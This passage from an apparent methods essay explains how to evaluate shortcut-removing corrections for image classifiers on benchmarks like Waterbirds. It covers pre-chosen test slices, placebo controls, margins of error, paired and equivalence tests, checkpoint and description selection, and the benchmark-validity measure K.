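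For a classifier, the equivalent of the audit is a set of slices that weren't used to write the description, make the training data or choose the final model. An improvement on these slices may be generic or may reflect a broader rule. A broader rule is the better explanation if a placebo doesn't produce the same improvement and the model also relies less on related features.

### Choosing the slices before seeing the results

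Searching through hundreds of slices after the correction will turn up a few that improved and a few that got worse. With 20 independent slices and a 5% significance level, the chance that at least one shows a false change is 64%. A short list of slices written beforehand avoids most of this problem if it gives the expected direction of change for each.

A slice made of the baseline's own mistakes is a bad one because it is biased against the baseline. Suppose that each training run has a 70% chance of getting any given image right, independently of other runs. The baseline scores 0% on the images it got wrong, while a second run of the same method will score about 70% on them. Real runs agree with each other much more than this, but the bias remains. Taori and colleagues show a similar effect with ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate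 than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. SpuriVerse has a similar bias against GPT-4o, whose mistakes supplied the questions. GPT-4o tied for the lowest score of 15 models on the real questions, at 15.3%, but had the third-highest score on the generated pictures.

The experimenter can still use the baseline's errors to find candidate groups. They can split the held-out images in two, study the baseline's mistakes in one half, and write a rule that describes those mistakes using only the input, such as "small birds against branches". They then use the rule to select images from the other half, whether or not the baseline got them right.

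No procedure will find every shortcut, since *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that two causal explanations can fit the same training data and disagree about which feature is stable. Someone has to bring in knowledge from outside the data. For Waterbirds, a list might look like this:

| Slice | Expected if the correction removed the background shortcut |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | Clear gain |
| Landbirds on water, which the description didn't mention | Gain, since the same feature misleads |
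| Waterbirds on water | No change or a small loss |
| Small, blurred or partly hidden birds, with backgrounds balanced | Little change |
| Birds whose colour or pose is typical of the other class, with backgrounds balanced | Little change, and a loss would suggest another shortcut |
| Random groups of images of the same sizes | No change beyond chance |

Balancing the backgrounds within the middle slices matters because, if blurred birds mostly appeared on unusual backgrounds, removing the named background shortcut would also improve accuracy on them. The random groups show how much accuracy moves by chance in groups of that size. It also helps if a second person, who hasn't read the description, proposes a few of the slices and withholds their images until training is over. The experimenter then runs the baseline, the placebo and the real correction on all the slices and reports every result,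 including those where accuracy did not change.

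## Sample sizes, model selection and the choice of benchmark

The controls described so far all subtract one accuracy from another, such as the placebo's from the correction's. Both accuracies come from a limited number of test images and training runs, so they would differ somewhat even if the description contributed nothing. On Waterbirds, the limit is the size of the rare groups. *ExMap* (2024) reports that the test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background but only 642 waterbirds on each.

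### The margin of error on 642 images

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for language models, and they apply equally to image classifiers. If a model gets a share p of n independent images right, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At 80% accuracy on 642 images, the standard error is 1.6 points and the interval is 3.1 points either way. For the difference between two independent results, the squared standard errors add up, which gives 4.4 points either way.

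The margin of error is smaller at higher accuracies, but it can still exceed the difference between two methods. In the same comparison on Waterbirds, LADDER reached 91.4% and DFR 88.2%. The difference is 3.2 points, with a margin of 3.3 points if the two results are treated as independent. The problem is worse on UrbanCars, where some gaps are measured on 125 images. With that many images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of 7 points.

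The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Miller gives the example of a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. A counterfactual test that pastes each bird onto ten backgrounds has the same problem. The simplest solution is to average the results for each bird, then use the number of birds as the sample size.

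These margins apply to a group chosen in advance, whereas worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a correction brings both waterbird groups to a true accuracy of 80%, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 79.1%. A baseline with one clearly worst group doesn't have this bias, so worst-group accuracy slightly understates the benefit of corrections that even out the groups.

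The group with the lowest accuracy can also change after a correction. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested prompts for detecting toxic comments in six languages. One prompt raised a language model's accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Reporting the gain on the originally worst group alongside the change in worst-group accuracy reveals such cases.

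### Comparing two models on the same images

A correction and its placebo normally face the same test images, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Only the images on which they disagree tell us which is better. Suppose the 642 waterbirds on land divide like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Placebo right | Placebo wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correction right | 469 | 45 |
| Correction wrong | 25 | 103 |

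The correction gets 80.1% right and the placebo 76.9%, a difference of 3.1 points. As independent results, they would have a margin of 4.5 points, and the difference could easily be chance. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard one for such data, uses only the 45 and the 25:

(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) = 5.7.

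A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The paired margin is 2.5 points, so the data now favour the correction, at least for these two trained models.

It also helps to calculate beforehand how small a difference a study could detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. If the models disagree on 10% of images, the smallest detectable difference is 3.5 points with pairing, compared with 6.3 points for two independent results at 80% accuracy. Detecting a difference of 2 points with pairing would take about 2,000 images in the group. The 10% is realistic, since Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT and its placebos disagreed on 8% to 10% of questions.

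Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose a description really raises the score by 1 point and the standard error is 1.25 points. Only an observed gain above about 2.4 points would be significant, so every significant gain would be more than double the true one. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements they collected from papers on language tasks came from comparisons with an adequate chance of detecting them.

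### Several training runs

A larger test set doesn't reduce variation between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as a doctor visiting a lawyer and a lawyer visiting a doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. One run of a correction and one run of its placebo could therefore differ widely on a shortcut test even if the description had no effect.

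Waterbirds results vary less, but the amount depends on the method. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gives worst-group accuracies of 64.9 ± 1.5 for standard training and 73.1 ± 7.1 for CVaR DRO, which trains on the examples with the highest losses. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points for both the correction and the placebo, the 95% margin on the difference between their averages is:

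| Runs of each | Margin |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

Several of the studies above used three runs, which are enough to confirm a gain of 15 points but not one of 5. Matching the runs can help. If the correction retrains only the last layer, the experimenter can start each correction run and its matching placebo run from the same frozen network, then analyse the difference within each pair.

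The table covers only the variation between runs on a fixed set of images. To estimate how much the difference would vary with new runs and new bird images, one can resample both the runs and the images thousands of times, recompute the difference each time, and take the middle 95% of the results.

### Showing that a placebo works equally well

A correction that doesn't significantly beat its placebo may still be better than it, because a small enough study will fail to find almost any difference. Shrestha and colleagues relied partly on such non-significant results when they concluded that the description made no difference. Evidence that the correction and the placebo perform equally well has to come from an equivalence test, which starts by fixing a margin below which a difference would be too small to matter.

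For a correction that gains 20 points over standard training, one might decide in advance that a description worth less than 3 of them is negligible. The test then asks whether the 90% interval for A_d − A_p lies entirely between −3 and +3. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end.) Some invented results show how this differs from an ordinary significance test:

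| A_d − A_p | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | −3.9 to 5.9 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Equivalent |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 to 2.8 | A real difference, but negligible |
| 8.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 to 10.5 | The description matters |

The top two results would both be "not significant" in an ordinary test, but only one of them is evidence that the description added little.

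Showing that two models are equivalent takes a lot of data. If two equally accurate models disagree on 10% of 642 images, a study has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the margin is at least 3.7 points. A margin of 2 points needs about 2,100 images. Variation between runs raises both figures. The margin has to be written down before the runs start, because anyone who picks it after seeing the confidence interval can make nearly any result look equivalent.

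### Choosing the checkpoint

Training produces many checkpoints of a model, and researchers using Waterbirds usually keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. If the validation set has the same proportions as the test set, each waterbird group has about 133 images, and an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 3.5 points. The selected checkpoint's lead over the others will therefore often be partly due to chance.

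Smaller validation sets make this much worse. In most of the experiments in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, each minority group had two validation images. A model that gets each image right half the time has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so among 20 unrelated settings at least one would almost certainly score 100%. Even on a medical dataset with about a dozen validation images in its smallest group, the selection rule picked a setting with 76.6% average group accuracy on the test set, though another would have reached 81.1%.

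Ignoring the groups during model selection is also risky. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites drops of over 20% in worst-group test accuracy when researchers select by average validation accuracy without group labels. But *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found in simulations that overall loss was often the more reliable criterion when data were scarce. Both results can hold, because the better criterion depends on how many validation images the rare groups have.

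A reasonable remedy is to treat all checkpoints within one standard error of the best as tied and choose among them by a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest average over the groups. The rule should be the same for the correction and every control. Even a shared rule can favour one method, since Idrissi and colleagues found that group DRO peaked early and then declined while group subsampling stayed more stable. Also reporting accuracy at the end of training would show how much the results depend on stopping at the right moment.

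If the placebo run's checkpoint is selected using the true groups, the validation set gives that run information about the background, which could make the description appear less useful. Each run's checkpoint should therefore be selected using the groups produced from that run's own description. A second comparison, with both checkpoints selected using the true groups, would show how much the choice of groups affects the result.

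### Choosing the description

Someone who reads the test errors before writing a description tailors the correction to those images. The description may fit coincidences in that sample, such as a few pelicans in front of one bamboo grove, and the test will then overstate the gain on new images. Writing the description from validation errors and leaving the test set unexamined until the end avoids this problem. If someone has already looked at the test errors, the evaluation needs new test images.

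For public benchmarks, the language model's training data may already describe the shortcut. Papers about Waterbirds name the background as the shortcut, so a language model trained on them could name it without learning anything from the classifier's mistakes. A less familiar dataset, or a newly planted shortcut, would better test whether the language model can diagnose a shortcut from those mistakes.

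Testing many descriptions and reporting the best one inflates the result, just as trying many settings does. If 20 descriptions are as good as the placebo, and the measured differences have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, the best description will appear to beat the placebo by 2.3 points on average.

Marchenko and Somov measured this effect with prompts, which present the same problem without retraining. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points over the original prompt. They resampled the test examples 4,000 times to find out what gain chance alone would give. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, so that no prompt had a true advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, so chance alone would be expected to produce a larger gain than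 the best prompt did. On MultiNLI (MNLI), the best gain was 3.8 points, against 1.4 expected by chance, and it passed the test.

The cleanest remedy is to choose the description on validation data and evaluate only that one on the test set. If several must be evaluated on the test set, Holm's correction controls the risk of a false positive. With 20 descriptions, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison made, not just those a user might prefer to report. Giving the placebo an equal tuning budget would mean comparing the best of 20 real descriptions with the best of 20 wrong ones.

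A written plan fixes all these choices in advance, and it can reveal how many of the researchers' expectations were wrong. Marchenko and Somov recorded 18 predictions before collecting the data for their follow-up studies. Five held, four held in part and nine failed. They also tested four significant gains on two other language models, and none of the four replicated.

### What makes a benchmark a test of shortcuts

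Even a precise comparison is of little use if the benchmark doesn't measure reliance on a shortcut. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) started with the results for 22 methods in *Change is Hard* and found that the methods ranked differently across benchmarks. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, which contains photographs of objects in contexts such as grass, water or dim light. Across all the methods, accuracies on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

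Chance probably accounts for some of this. The best of 22 methods on one benchmark will tend to look worse on another, for the same reason that the best of 36 prompts disappoints. The worst group on NICO++ also seems to be tiny, since Bell and colleagues report accuracies of 37.78%, 35.56% and 33.33% on it, which match 17/45, 16/45 and 15/45. When they ran the methods themselves, with three seeds each, LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, did best on Waterbirds, ahead of DFR. Still, a fall from first to second-last is larger than one would expect if both benchmarks measured the same ability well.

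They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

1. Standard training must fail on some groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. The benchmark must separate the methods. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. The benchmark must agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem, a property called convergent validity.

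To decide which benchmarks are similar, they define K, the task difficulty due to spurious correlation:

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, standard model) ].

X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. The reweighted model has the same architecture as the standard one, but is trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. K is high when this reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable. The size of the values suggests that K is an average per image. If so, the value of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that the reweighted model gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the standard model does.

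For convergent validity, they plot a benchmark's agreement with each of the others against the difference in K between the two. Agreement should fall as the difference grows, and the last column of the table below shows how steeply it falls. Citybirds is their own version of Waterbirds, with urban and rural backgrounds.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
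|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

They judge that ImageNetBG meets none of the requirements and that MultiNLI fails only on convergent validity. The difference between passing and failing is sometimes small. MetaShift passes with a spread across methods of 3.0, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.2.

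A K near zero means reweighting the groups hardly helped the worst-performing group, so the labelled shortcut probably wasn't the main reason that group was hard. If a language-guided correction raises accuracy on such a benchmark, the gain is weak evidence that the correction removed a shortcut. Better features or more varied data are more likely explanations.

### Where K misleads

K depends on reweighting working, so it will be low for a network that has memorized its rare examples, even if that network relies heavily on the shortcut. This may explain the result on MultiNLI, where K is slightly negative with groups based on negation words, even though Ravuru and Srivastava's edits showed that BERT responds to negation on the same data.

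Missing labels can also produce a low K. The version of ImageNetBG that Bell and colleagues used has no background labels, so correction methods fall back on class labels. Its K of −0.01 is therefore not evidence that backgrounds are unimportant in those images. Deliberately flipping some of the group labels on Waterbirds also made K worse at detecting the shortcut.

A high K is ambiguous too, because equalizing the groups also equalizes the classes, and balancing the classes helps on CelebA by itself. Part of CelebA's K of 2.39 may therefore reflect class imbalance. Replacing the standard model in the formula with one trained on balanced classes would remove that part.

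K changed as expected in most of the checks. On Waterbirds, it rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the link between bird and background or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave almost the same values. But K depends on the model as well as the dataset, and they used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They warn against comparing K between image and text datasets, which also weakens the case against MultiNLI, since most of the benchmarks it did not agree with contain images.

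They suggest that practitioners compute K for their own data and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This method of choosing beat the alternatives on four of eight datasets and tied on one. Its largest lead was 1.1 points, so with three seeds the evidence for it is weak.

### Newer benchmarks and larger test sets

UrbanCars is a natural next choice because it has two shortcuts, but Bell and colleagues did not compute K for it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes UrbanCars as much more challenging than CelebA. *Spawrious* (2023) adds tests in which several classes share several backgrounds, and evaluates models in settings absent from training. Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels reinforce views that could harm people who don't fit those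 labels.

Another approach is to change the test images within a familiar benchmark. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* altered the make-up of the minority groups, for instance the mix of species among the rare Waterbirds images. On CelebA, a method that had been slightly ahead on the standard test lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy. A correction that had removed the shortcut could also lose accuracy under such a change, because the new images may be harder. The placebo and the matched controls should therefore be evaluated on the altered test too.

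More test images are easy to make for Waterbirds. Pasting every test bird onto both water and land would double the size of each group and cut the margin of error for the waterbird groups at 80% accuracy from 3.1 points to 2.2. It would also produce 1,284 counterfactual pairs of waterbird images, so the same images could be used to measure both accuracy and reliance on the background.
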